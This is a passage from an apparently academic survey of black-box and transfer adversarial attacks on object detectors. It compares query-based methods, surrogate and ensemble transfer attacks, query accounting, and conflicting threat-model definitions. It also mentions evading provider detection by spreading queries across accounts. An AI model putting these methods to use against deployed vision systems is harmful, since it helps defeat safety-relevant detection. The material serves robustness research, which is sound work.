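| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

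Without the last probability, the attack needed more than fifty times as many queries. Newer attacks need far fewer, particularly when any wrong label will do. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best score-based attacks on classifiers need dozens of queries per image and decision-based ones need thousands. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

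### Two attacks that search over rectangles

Detectors have taken more queries to attack than those figures suggest. Liang and colleagues describe the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA), first presented in 2021, as the first query attack on object detectors. Its demanding goal is for every box that the detector returns to have either the wrong label or an IoU of less than 0.5 with the true boxes.

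PRFA adapts Square Attack in three ways. It searches only where objects are likely to be, which in the reported experiments it judged from the target's own boxes. It reverses the sign of the perturbation in half of each square, so that one half gets brighter where the other gets darker, because different noise on neighbouring parts of an object tends to break the detection into separate boxes. It also changes up to four places per query. While a box's score is above 0.90, the attack tries to reduce its overlap with the true box, and below 0.90 it works on the score. (The printed formula for that second stage also uses the best score among the other classes, which a detector that returns only the top score would not reveal.)

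Liang and colleagues tested PRFA on 100 COCO images with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13 steps out of 255) and a limit of 4,000 queries. They also adapted several attacks on classifiers to the same task. GARSDC, a later attack from the same lead author, used a similar set-up. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a genetic algorithm that keeps a small population of perturbations, passes parts of the stronger ones to the weaker ones, and adds random mutations. It is designed to create false detections as well as remove true ones.

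The table gives mAP after each attack, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, with average queries per image in brackets.

| Target | No attack | NES | Square Attack | PRFA | GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.49 (4,000) | 0.28 (3,786) | 0.21 (3,331) | – |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.41 (3,958) | 0.25 (3,192) | 0.24 (2,949) | – |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.52 (4,000) | 0.23 (3,505) | 0.20 (3,500) | 0.04 (1,837) |
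| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.53 (4,000) | 0.21 (3,578) | 0.23 (3,395) | 0.15 (3,106) |
| GFL | 0.59 | – | 0.33 (3,751) | 0.31 (3,570) | 0.16 (1,838) |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | – | 0.32 (3,502) | 0.31 (3,220) | 0.23 (2,691) |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | – | 0.25 (3,591) | 0.25 (3,697) | 0.12 (2,817) |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | – | 0.45 (3,957) | 0.41 (3,925) | 0.28 (2,938) |

Within 4,000 queries, estimating gradients with NES barely lowered mAP, while Square Attack, a random search using square perturbations, cut it by about half or more on most targets. PRFA's refinements made less difference than the switch from NES to Square Attack. They lowered mAP from 0.28 to 0.21 on Faster R-CNN, but on FCOS plain Square Attack lowered it slightly more than PRFA did.

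The PRFA experiments also give a rough indication of how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Three gradient-based white-box attacks on the same Faster R-CNN reduced its mAP to between 0.01 and 0.05, while PRFA reduced it to 0.21, although the budgets may not have been identical.

Much of GARSDC's lead over PRFA comes from its starting point. GARSDC is a hybrid attack that starts from perturbations computed with full gradients on two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, rather than from a clean image. On GFL, giving PRFA a starting perturbation from another detector lowered mAP from 0.31 to 0.21, most of the way to GARSDC's 0.16. On YOLOX, the same start made no difference to PRFA, and GARSDC improved from 0.31 to 0.23 only when it drew on both detectors. The GARSDC paper suggests that ATSS may have fallen as far as 0.04 because the starting perturbation happened to suit it.

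In the FCOS row, the two papers report identical scores and query counts for Square Attack and PRFA, but the PRFA paper lists the backbone as ResNet-50 and the GARSDC paper lists it as ResNeXt-101. If the later paper copied the earlier results, the 0.15 may come from a different model than the 0.21 and 0.23.

### BlackCAtt, with and without confidence scores

BlackCAtt, introduced by Navaratnarajah and colleagues in *Out-of-the-box*, first uses queries to find the pixels a detection depends on, then attacks those pixels. A tool called ReX covers parts of the image, checks each time whether the detection remains, and ranks the pixels by their influence. From this ranking it extracts a minimal sufficient pixel set, a smallest set of pixels that still produces the detection when a neutral value replaces all the others. For YOLOv11, 62% of these sets extended beyond the bounding box. BlackCAtt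 adds noise to the part of the set outside the box, the part inside it, or all of it, then reduces the change as far as it can.

This works with boxes and labels alone. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested it on COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered image stayed within a limit on perceptual distance, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look.

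| YOLOv11, boxes and labels only | Detection removed | Label changed | False detection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Noise around the edge of the box | 10.0% | 4.4% | 23.1% |
| BlackCAtt, blended version | 28.4% | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| BlackCAtt, Gaussian version with another ranking tool (DRISE) | 32.7% | 21.8% | 53.3% |

Choosing the right pixels clearly helps. But the two comparison methods only add noise, without searching, so the table does not show how BlackCAtt would compare with a proper decision-based attack, such as a walk along the detection boundary.

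When the attacker also gets confidence scores and a loss function, BlackCAtt can guide a score-based search. Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared this version with Square Attack, PRFA and Sparse-RS, a random search over a few strongly altered pixels. Sparse-RS removed the YOLOv11 detection in 76.9% of cases when it could alter 0.5% of the image. BlackCAtt's version with the same limit removed it in 58.2%, but its changes were much less visible, with an average perceptual distance of 0.07, compared with 0.24 for Sparse-RS.

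These rates do not show how much the confidence scores helped the attacks, because the two sets of tests limited distortion in different ways. More feedback also does not always make an attack stronger. The target detector and the attack's goal mattered at least as much as the scores. Sparse-RS removed the detection in only 18.0% of cases on the transformer detector RT-DETR, and in 13.0% on YOLOv11 when images contained several detections. Changing a label was harder than removing a box for every method, and on YOLOv11 with scores, no method changed the label in more than 6% of cases.

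### How to count queries

In the BlackCAtt experiments, Square Attack needed an average of 274 queries to remove a detection on YOLOv11. In the PRFA experiments, it averaged between 3,192 and 3,786. Part of the gap comes from the different goals, since removing one detection is easier than spoiling every box in a crowded image. Another part probably comes from how failed attacks were counted. Square Attack succeeded on only 27.7% of the images in the BlackCAtt test, which had a limit of 3,500 iterations, so counting the failures at that limit would have put the average above 2,500. The 274 therefore seems to cover only successful attacks, whereas the PRFA averages seem to include failures, since many of them are at or close to the 4,000 limit.

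Averaging query counts over only the successful attempts can make a weak attack look efficient. An attack that fools the detector on one image in a hundred after ten queries, and fails on the rest, would have an average of ten. The average therefore needs to be reported with the success rate and the query limit per image.

Preparation also uses queries. BlackCAtt needs about 2,125 per image to find the pixel set, which Navaratnarajah and colleagues state but leave out of the averages in their table. Their guided sparse attack averaged 133 queries for removal, compared with 432 for Sparse-RS, but it needed about 2,260 with preparation included. The attacker can reuse the pixel set for other goals on the same image, but even with three goals, the average is about 840 queries per goal.

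*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that an attack can run for fewer iterations than its query budget because generating one new candidate image may take several queries. For example, one iteration of NES with 25 noise patterns takes 50 queries.

Wording can also mislead. The abstract of the GARSDC paper reports that the attack reduces queries "by about 1000 times", which reads like a thousandfold reduction, but the results section gives the reduction as 980 queries per image. Averaged over the six detectors in the table above, GARSDC used about 2,540 queries and PRFA about 3,550, a reduction of less than a third. Neither figure includes the gradient steps on Faster R-CNN and SSD. Omitting them is fair in a count of queries to the target, but they are part of the attacker's work.

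### What services return, and what people notice

How realistic score-based attacks are depends on what real services return. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) find in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that commercial vision services such as api4ai and Clarifai often disclose confidence scores for the top few results. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a varying number of top labels, while the Google Photos app showed labels without scores.

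Panebianco and colleagues then asked whether attacks that use such scores would work outside the laboratory. They compared Square Attack, two versions of SimBA, another random search, and their own attack, ECLIPSE, which smooths its estimated gradients and uses a local model to decide where to search. The attacks had to make an image classifier mistake cats for dogs, so the results apply to detectors only by analogy.

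| Attack | Survived JPEG compression | Rated unaltered or only slightly altered |
|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 82.3% |

The first column counts images whose confidence in the wrong label fell by less than 0.05 after compression. Panebianco and colleagues also report "adversarial success" for ECLIPSE after compression in 89% of cases, but that figure includes every image whose confidence fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as confidence in the wrong label passes 0.5, so an image could lose 0.2 and no longer fool the classifier. Any service that recompresses uploads would weaken all four attacks.

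The second column comes from a survey of 127 people, who rated how altered each picture looked. More than half rated the changes in the Square Attack images "very much visible". Those images had a perturbation budget of 0.05, the same as in the PRFA and GARSDC experiments, and both of those attacks also work with blocks. The survey didn't include images from PRFA or GARSDC, but it seems unlikely that their changes would go unnoticed at the same budget.

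The provider may also detect an attack. A simple classifier trained on frequency patterns separated Square Attack images from clean ones almost perfectly, though it did no better than chance against ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE needs a median of 8,125 queries per image to achieve this, however, and a provider can look for bursts of similar requests. Panebianco and colleagues suggest that an attacker would need to spread the requests across several accounts.

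Attackers can avoid most of these queries by computing perturbations on their own models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) builds each perturbation on 20 surrogate models and uses the target's outputs only to adjust it. Against Google Cloud Vision's label detection, which returns no boxes, it changed the top label on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries. EBAD, the mislabelling attack from the earlier benchmark, applies the same combination of surrogates and queries to detectors.

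## Black-box as no access: attacks built on other detectors

An attacker who gets no response from the target can still build an attack on a surrogate, a detector they have full access to, and rely on it to work on the target too. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), a study of image classifiers, defines such a transfer attack as one in which the attacker has the architecture, parameters and gradients of one or more surrogates and sends the target no queries while generating the attack.

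### From surrogate to target

Suppose the attacker wants to hide the stop sign in the street photograph from a Faster R-CNN. They have no access to that detector while making the perturbation, but they have downloaded a YOLOv3 to use as a surrogate. They run an ordinary white-box attack on the YOLOv3, using its loss and gradients, and then submit the altered image to the Faster R-CNN. An attacker with several surrogates can maximise a weighted sum of their losses to look for one perturbation that fools all of them.

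Unlike an attacker who queries the target, this attacker can read every candidate box inside the surrogate, so they can keep lowering the stop sign's score long after its box has disappeared from the output. Lowering the score further helps because the target will score the sign differently than the surrogate does.

An attacker who builds an attack on other detectors does not learn whether it works on the target until they use it. *ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks detectors of faked faces, makes this a rule for experiments. Researchers run only the final image through the target, once, and use the result only for reporting. They can break this rule without noticing, for example by trying ten settings on the target and publishing the one that lowers its mAP most. The attack's design then depends on the target's output.

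### Why an attack on one detector can fool another

*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a transferred adversarial example as a noisy version of one built on the target itself. A little noise rarely changes a classifier's output, so an image close to one that fools the target will often fool it too. This requires the surrogate and the target to respond to images in similar ways.

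An attack built on one detector can also work on others that share its backbone. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues) divides a detector into the backbone, a neck that combines its features and a head that outputs boxes and labels. Necks and heads vary greatly, but many detectors use the same backbone, often a ResNet. One experiment used adversarial images made with the TOG attack on VFNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. The images cut the mAP of DETR, which has a transformer head but the same backbone, from 0.623 to 0.046. On YOLOX, which has a different backbone, mAP fell only from 0.717 to 0.405. All the detectors were trained on COCO, so training data does not explain the gap, but YOLOX also differs from VFNet in ways other than its backbone.

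Shared training data can also matter. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compares 3,540 pairs of models for each attack. Having exactly the same backbone helped one attack transfer most, while shared pretraining and training data helped another most.

Training methods can also lead models to learn similar features. Awad and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial examples to resist them. Ordinary targets had 32.88% accuracy under attacks built on ordinary surrogates and 26.58% under attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates. Adversarially trained targets had 48.09% and 13.16%, respectively. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives different models similar robust features and therefore a shared weakness.

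### Why detectors are harder than classifiers

Detectors have less in common with one another than classifiers do. Most classifiers output one list of probabilities and train with similar losses, so an attack that lowers the probability of "stop sign" in one classifier has an obvious counterpart in another. But an attack on YOLOv3's objectness score is fitted to a quantity that DETR does not compute. Ding and colleagues attribute TOG's weaker transfer to this kind of overfitting to the surrogate's neck and head.

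Box selection adds to the problem. The attacker may suppress every candidate box that the surrogate places on the stop sign, but the target can propose boxes with other sizes and positions. If even one stays above the threshold, the target still detects the sign.

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how well clothing patches designed to hide pedestrians transfer between detectors. A patch trained on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2. Patches trained on YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN, where a plain white patch succeeded about 5% of the time. Patches transferred better from Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, to YOLO models (about 74% success) than from YOLO models to Deformable DETR (16.19% to 61.90%).

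Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to mismatched heads and training objectives, but the detectors also had different backbones, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The low scores on Faster R-CNN are hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, where a patch trained on YOLOv2 succeeded against Faster R-CNN 79.24% of the time.

### Imitating an ensemble with one surrogate

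The usual remedy for overfitting to one surrogate is to attack several at once, which takes more computation and requires suitable models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, try to get the same benefit from a single surrogate. Their attack trains one patch that hides people in any photograph, and at each training step it varies three things:

- **The input.** The attack crops, resizes, rotates and recolours the photographs slightly.
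- **The surrogate.** A technique called ShakeDrop randomly changes the strength of the network's residual blocks, which add a correction to their own input.
- **The patch.** In 90% of cases, a grey square covers part of the patch, so that the attack cannot depend on one small area.

For a residual block with input $z$ and correction $F(z)$, ShakeDrop computes

$$z' = z + (\beta + \alpha - \beta\alpha)\,F(z)$$

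where $\beta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. If $\beta$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the block works normally. If $\beta$ is 0, the bracket equals $\alpha$, so the correction can be anything from absent to doubled. Each training step therefore uses a slightly different network.

Huang and colleagues used YOLOv2 as the surrogate and tested the patch on seven other detectors: five YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and SSD. They counted each detector's own output on the clean image as correct, so mAP without a patch is 100% by definition.

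| Patch | Average mAP on the seven targets |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | 75.0% |
| AdvPatch, the older attack that T-SEA builds on | 36.5% |
| AdvPatch with two changes to its training | 16.6% |
| T-SEA | 9.2% |

Most of the improvement over AdvPatch came from using a steadier learning rate and a smaller patch during training. The imitation ensemble added the last 7.4 points.

The choice of surrogate mattered even more. T-SEA lowered average mAP to 10.9% with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, but only to 47.9% with YOLOv3-tiny. Even the older AdvPatch, trained on Faster R-CNN, transferred better than T-SEA trained on YOLOv3.

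These patches transferred between detector designs much more easily than one would expect from the low scores in the AdvSerial matrix. T-SEA's YOLOv2 patch reduced Faster R-CNN to 16.4%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports successful transfer in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN.

A patch that transfers between models can still fail on new kinds of images. *AdvSerial* tested the original T-SEA patch on simulated clothing seen from a high camera. The patch succeeded only 46.29% of the time on YOLOv2, the surrogate it was trained on, and small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still found about 95% to 98% of the people. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) finds a similar weakness in driving scenes, where patches trained on low-resolution photographs usually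 perform poorly on high-resolution ones.

### Changing the other objects in the scene

Detectors use surrounding objects as evidence, and an attack can exploit this. In an example from *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021), the attacker wants the detector to label a bird in a photograph as a table. Because chairs often appear with tables, the attack also makes the detector label a second bird as a chair, and may make it detect a chair that is not there.

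To choose these helper objects, Cai and colleagues count how often each pair of classes appears together in a public image set. They then draw the helpers' labels at random according to those frequencies, and place any added object at a typical distance and size. They compute the perturbation with TOG-style gradient steps on two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The attack starts without helpers and adds one at a time.

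After each addition, the attacker tests the image on the target and stops if the attack succeeds. This takes two to six queries, so the method is a hybrid attack under the definitions used here, despite its name. Cai and colleagues point out that they use the responses only to decide when to stop, not to estimate gradients. But the stopping rule still selects a version of the image that works on that target.

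The table averages the success rates over six targets, including two transformer detectors, with a perturbation budget of 10 steps out of 255.

| What the attack changes | VOC images | COCO images |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen object | 17.6% | 10.5% |
| The object, plus helpers with random labels | 26.7% | 13.9% |
| The object, plus helpers chosen by context | 29.2% | 17.6% |

Random helpers produced most of the gain on VOC and about half of it on COCO. The attacks with helpers could try several versions of each image, while the attack without them apparently had one try, so part of the gain may come from the extra tries and not from context.

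A follow-up paper, *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022), shows how much such checks can help. Its attack makes no queries and relabels all the objects together, choosing the label changes that had most often succeeded on the surrogate. The target also has a defence that rejects combinations of objects never seen together in the training data. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, RetinaNet as the target and the same budget of 10, this zero-query attack succeeded on 23.2% of images. An attack that added helpers one at a time succeeded on 14.8% without feedback. When it used the target's responses, only to decide whether to continue, it succeeded on 21.6% after one query and 35.8% after five.

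### Distorting features instead of outputs

OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion), the attack by Ding and colleagues, avoids the surrogate's head altogether. It attacks the backbone's features, which are more likely to resemble those of the target. The attacker maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\left(F_{ij}(T(\tilde{x})) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\right)^2$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of $N_i$ feature values at stage $i$ of the backbone, $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one. $T$ is a small random rotation or resizing followed by a blur, and $k$ is 3.

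Suppose a feature has the value 4 on the stop sign in the clean image. The formula compares the feature's value in the altered image with three times the clean value, 12. At first the altered image also gives about 4, so the attack can increase the difference by pushing the feature down. Just beside the sign, the clean value is near 0, and so is three times that value. A small rotation may move some of the sign's response there, giving a value of 1, and the attack then increases the difference by pushing this feature up. As the response weakens on the sign and grows around it, the detector stops reporting the original box and often reports false ones nearby.

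Ding and colleagues built the attack on one surrogate at a time and tested the attacked images on seven other detectors, with a perturbation budget of 5 out of 255 intensity levels. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Without an attack, the detectors scored between 0.521 and 0.717.

| Surrogate | Backbone | After TOG | After OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.373 | 0.118 |
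| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 0.215 | 0.042 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 0.130 | 0.039 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin Transformer | 0.123 | 0.054 |

OSFD transferred better from every surrogate, but the feature loss alone does not explain this. Without the random rotation, resizing and blur, OSFD on Faster R-CNN left an average of 0.195, worse than TOG's 0.130. Ding and colleagues had given TOG a different random resizing method to help it transfer. The backbone still mattered. OSFD images built on Faster R-CNN left FCOS, which has a ResNet-50, at 0.001 and YOLOX at 0.144.

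### Moving the boxes with the image

OSFD rotates images by at most 7 degrees, while transfer attacks on classifiers change them much more. At each step, the classifier attacks make several altered copies of the image, for example by cutting it into blocks and shuffling them, and average the gradients. Averaging favours perturbations that do not depend on one exact view of the image. These attacks had worked poorly on detectors, and Liang and Pun (2026) explain why in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*.

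If the attacker shuffles a photograph of a stop sign, a classifier's correct answer is still "stop sign". For a detector, the sign has moved but the correct box has not, so the loss compares the prediction with an empty patch of road. Liang and Pun apply the same movement to the boxes:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_{x}\, J\left(f_s(T_k(x)),\ T^{s}_k(y)\right)$$

Here $f_s$ is the surrogate, $J$ is its loss, $T_k$ is the full random change to copy $k$, and $T^{s}_k$ is the part of $T_k$ that moves parts of the image. If a cut passes through a box, the method may split the box into pieces.

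Liang and Pun tested four attacks originally designed for classifiers on 5,000 COCO images, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. They used the small YOLOv5-s as the surrogate. The averages below cover the nine other detectors, whose mAP averaged 40.3% on clean images.

| Attack | mAP with fixed boxes | mAP with moved boxes |
|---|---|---|
| DEM | 11.8% | 4.3% |
| SIA | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| BSR | 22.2% | 6.1% |
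| I-C | 28.0% | 5.3% |

I-C, the attack that gained most, had been weak even on the surrogate. With fixed boxes it reduced the surrogate's mAP only from 38.9% to 19.8%, although it had full access to the surrogate's gradients. With moved boxes it reduced the mAP to 0.8%. Poor results on a target can therefore come from an error in the attack on the surrogate, and not only from a failure to transfer.

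The improved attacks also worked across detector designs. The strongest, SIA with moved boxes, reduced Faster R-CNN's score from 33.7% to 1.3% and that of the transformer detector RT-DETR from 51.9% to 5.7%. SSD, an older one-stage detector, was affected least, falling from 24.9% to 10.6%.

### What the attacker still has

An attacker with no access can know a great deal about the target. Experiments usually provide some or all of the following:

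- **A model trained on the target's data.** Every detector in the OSFD, context-aware and AdvSerial experiments had trained on COCO. In the first two sets of experiments, all the detectors also came from the same toolkit, MMDetection.
- **The class list.** An attacker who wants the label "umbrella" has to know that the target uses it. When Cai and colleagues tested COCO-trained detectors on VOC images, they kept only the labels that both sets share.
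- **Typical scenes.** The zero-query attack assumes that the attacker knows the target's data distribution and which objects appear together in it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. The assumption may be fairly mild for everyday photographs, since the co-occurrence tables from VOC and COCO had an average correlation of 0.90.
- **The image size.** Ding and colleagues resized every image to 800 by 800 pixels, apparently for surrogates and targets alike. The perturbation would then not have had to survive a change of size.

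Some of this knowledge is easy to get, because public detectors come with their class lists and documentation. But an attacker who has it has a large advantage over one who knows only that a camera is running some detector.

### The blind model and the no-box model

Two stricter definitions from work on classifiers also limit the attacker's data. In Hosseini and colleagues' blind model, the attacker has no access at all to the target and only a limited set of labelled examples from the same distribution as the target's training data.

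Hosseini and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. The attacker trained a surrogate on 100 labelled images and validated it on another 50, while the target was trained on 50,000. The attacker then tried to make the target output a chosen wrong digit. Of the adversarial examples, 66% transferred with perturbations of 10% of the maximum possible size, and 78% transferred with perturbations of 20%. Small grey digits are a much easier case than street scenes, but the result shows that a surrogate does not always need the target's full training set.

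Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, define the no-box model more strictly than Chen and colleagues do, by withholding the training data too. The attacker has neither the target's training data nor its outputs, only some samples that the target would probably classify correctly. They add that the samples should be few. An attacker with as many images as the target's owner had could train a similar model, so withholding the training data would make little difference.

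A surrogate trained on so few images classifies poorly, but its early layers, which respond to simple patterns, can still resemble those of a well-trained network. Sun and colleagues therefore attack only these layers, altering an image until its early features resemble those of an image from another class. On seven ImageNet classifiers, this cut average accuracy from 67.0% to 26.2%, while a similar attack on the surrogate's final output cut it only to 40.7%. The budget was large, at about 25 steps out of 255. OSFD applies a related idea to detectors but uses a fully trained backbone.

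### Two detectors trained on COCO

Suppose an attacker downloads a YOLOv3 trained on COCO, builds an attack on it, and uses the result on a Faster R-CNN that somebody else trained on COCO. The attacker never queries the Faster R-CNN.

| Definition | What the attacker may have | Does the COCO case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack, Awad and colleagues | Any surrogate, but no queries while building the attack | Yes |
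| Blind model, Hosseini and colleagues | A limited labelled set like the target's data, and no contact | On contact yes, on data no |
| No-box model, Sun and colleagues | A few samples, but neither training data nor outputs | No |

Under the no-box model, it should make no difference whether the attacker downloaded only the weights and never opened a COCO image. Sun and colleagues restrict the number of samples so that the attacker cannot build a close copy of the target, and a surrogate already trained on the target's full training set gives the attacker the same advantage. The blind model is less clear because its definition gives no maximum size for a limited set, but the whole of COCO is hard to describe as limited.

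An attack that transfers between two COCO models is still a realistic threat to a company that deploys a public detector unchanged. Success between those models does not show how often an attack would work against a detector that a company trained from scratch on private photographs with its own classes, because the shared COCO data may have helped the attack transfer.

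## One attack, three labels: how published definitions disagree

Researchers who build an attack on one COCO detector and test it on another usually call the attack black-box, because the attacker never queries the target. Other researchers reserve the term for attacks in which the attacker queries the target and reads its outputs. Surveys also contradict each other on the definition.

### Six definitions and four attackers

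Four hypothetical attackers want the same detector to label the stop sign in the street photograph as an umbrella. The first has the detector's weights and computes gradients through it. The second uploads images and reads the boxes, labels and scores. The third uploads images but gets only boxes and labels. The fourth never contacts the detector, but trains a surrogate on the same COCO images that the detector was trained on.

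Two surveys classify the last three in nearly opposite ways. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) classifies query attacks as gray-box and transfer attacks as black-box. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes black-box attackers as querying the model and calls transfer attacks gray-box. The table compares these two surveys with four sources from earlier sections. Its first column assumes that the attacker also has everything else the definition requires, such as the training data.

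| Definition | Gradients of the target | Boxes, labels and scores | Boxes and labels only | No contact, same training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | White | Black | Black | Gray by knowledge, black by method |
| Nguyen and colleagues | White | Black | Black | Gray or black |
| Winter and colleagues | White | Black | Black | Black in their experiments |
| Guesmi and colleagues | White | Black | Black | Gray |
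| Zhang and colleagues | White | Gray | Gray | Black or gray |
| Yahn and colleagues | White | White, read literally | White, read literally | Black |

The six definitions agree only on how to classify an attacker who has access to gradients. An attacker who sees only the predicted boxes and labels is black-box in four definitions, gray-box in one and white-box in another.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that a black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but "might have query access". Their description of black-box attacks at prediction time, however, requires the attacker to submit samples to the model and read its predictions. Transfer attacks have a separate section, although the overview lists transferability among the black-box methods. The attacker with the COCO images fits two categories, because the taxonomy lists having data distributed like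 the training data as an example of gray-box knowledge and building an attack on another model as a black-box method.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from traditional taxonomies. They do so because a query attacker extracts some information directly from the target, while a transfer attacker extracts none. But they also count partial knowledge of the training set as gray-box and let a black-box attacker use public information. COCO is public, so an attacker who correctly guesses that the target was trained on it could fit either category.

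Guesmi and colleagues describe a black-box attacker who queries the target, uses its outputs to train a substitute that imitates it, and builds the attack on the substitute. The attack is then transferred to the target, as in their gray-box setting, so the two settings differ mainly in whether the target's outputs were used to train the substitute. This reverses the usual order, in which a gray-box attacker knows more about the target than a black-box attacker, because their gray-box attacker may know nothing about it.

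Yahn and colleagues, who introduced the AFOG attack, use two categories. Surrogate-based attacks, "also known as black-box", build the perturbation on other models. Victim-based attacks, which they equate with white-box attacks, run the target while building the perturbation. Taken literally, this makes an attack white-box even if it only uploads a single test image to a web service. They probably didn't mean this, but they do place GARSDC, the query attack that starts from perturbations built on other detectors, among the victim-based attacks in their text, while labeling it "Surrogate" in their results table.

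### What gray-box can mean

Most authors agree that gray-box means partial knowledge, but they disagree about which part is missing, and some mean knowledge of a defence rather than of the detector. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a 2020 survey, uses gray-box for tests in which the attacker is not given all the information about the defence. *ADC* (2021) attacks a detector protected by a check on whether objects fit their context. It uses gray-box for an attacker who trains a surrogate of the whole system on different images.

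| What the gray-box attacker has | What is missing | Who uses this meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture | The weights | Vassilev and colleagues, Winter and colleagues |
| The architecture and weights | The training data | Vassilev and colleagues |
| Data like the training data | The trained model | Vassilev and colleagues, *ADC* |
| The design of the defence | The defence's parameters | Nguyen and colleagues, describing another team's work |
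| The target's replies | Its internal workings | Zhang and colleagues |
| The target's loss value | The rest of its internal workings | Winter and colleagues |
| A different model | Any contact with the target | Guesmi and colleagues |

The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) ties gray-box attacks to knowledge of the target's structure, which can help an attacker build a better surrogate. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), another survey, defines them by how the attacker may interact with the model, and also predicts that this will produce a more accurate substitute.

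These attackers differ greatly in strength. One who lacks only the training data can run PGD exactly as a white-box attacker would, while one who has a different model and no contact with the target must rely on the attack transferring. Nguyen and colleagues' claim that gray-box attacks are typically weaker than white-box ones is therefore hard to test without first choosing a row of the table.

The labels do not even track how much the attacker knows. In *ADC*'s gray-box attacks, the surrogate system was trained on the VOC 2012 training and validation images, and the target on the VOC 2007 test images. These attacks fooled the target slightly less often than the paper's white-box attacks and got past the context check about as often. Many transfer experiments labeled black-box use surrogates and targets trained on the same COCO images, so those attackers know more about the target's training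 data than the gray-box attacker in *ADC*.

### How EBAD works

EBAD, the mislabelling attack discussed in several earlier comparisons, is labelled differently depending on which definition is used. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) introduced the method, which attacks several surrogates together, balances their influence, and then adjusts that balance according to how the target responds.

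The attacker first chooses the output they want, $y^*$, such as an umbrella where the stop sign is. They then look for an image within the perturbation budget that solves

$$x^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(f_i(x),\ y^*)$$

Here $f_i$ is one of $N$ surrogates, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is its training loss, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The attacker can solve this with ordinary PGD steps because they have full access to every surrogate. The main experiments used two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

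Giving both surrogates a weight of 1 works badly because detectors compute their losses on different scales. For this kind of attack, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so it made up most of the sum. With a budget of 10 out of 255, the equal-weight attack succeeded on YOLOv3 in 91.5% of images but on Faster R-CNN in only 27.9%. An attack that fails on one of its own surrogates is unlikely to work well on an unseen detector.

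Cai and colleagues correct for this by setting each weight to

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_j}{N\,\mathcal{L}_i}$$

Suppose the losses are 60 for YOLOv3 and 1 for Faster R-CNN. Their sum is 61, so YOLOv3 gets a weight of 61/120, or about 0.51, and Faster R-CNN gets 61/2, or 30.5. Each weighted loss is then 30.5. Balancing raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN to 71.1% and lowered it on YOLOv3 only to 85.7%. Balancing uses only the surrogates' losses, so it requires no information from the target.

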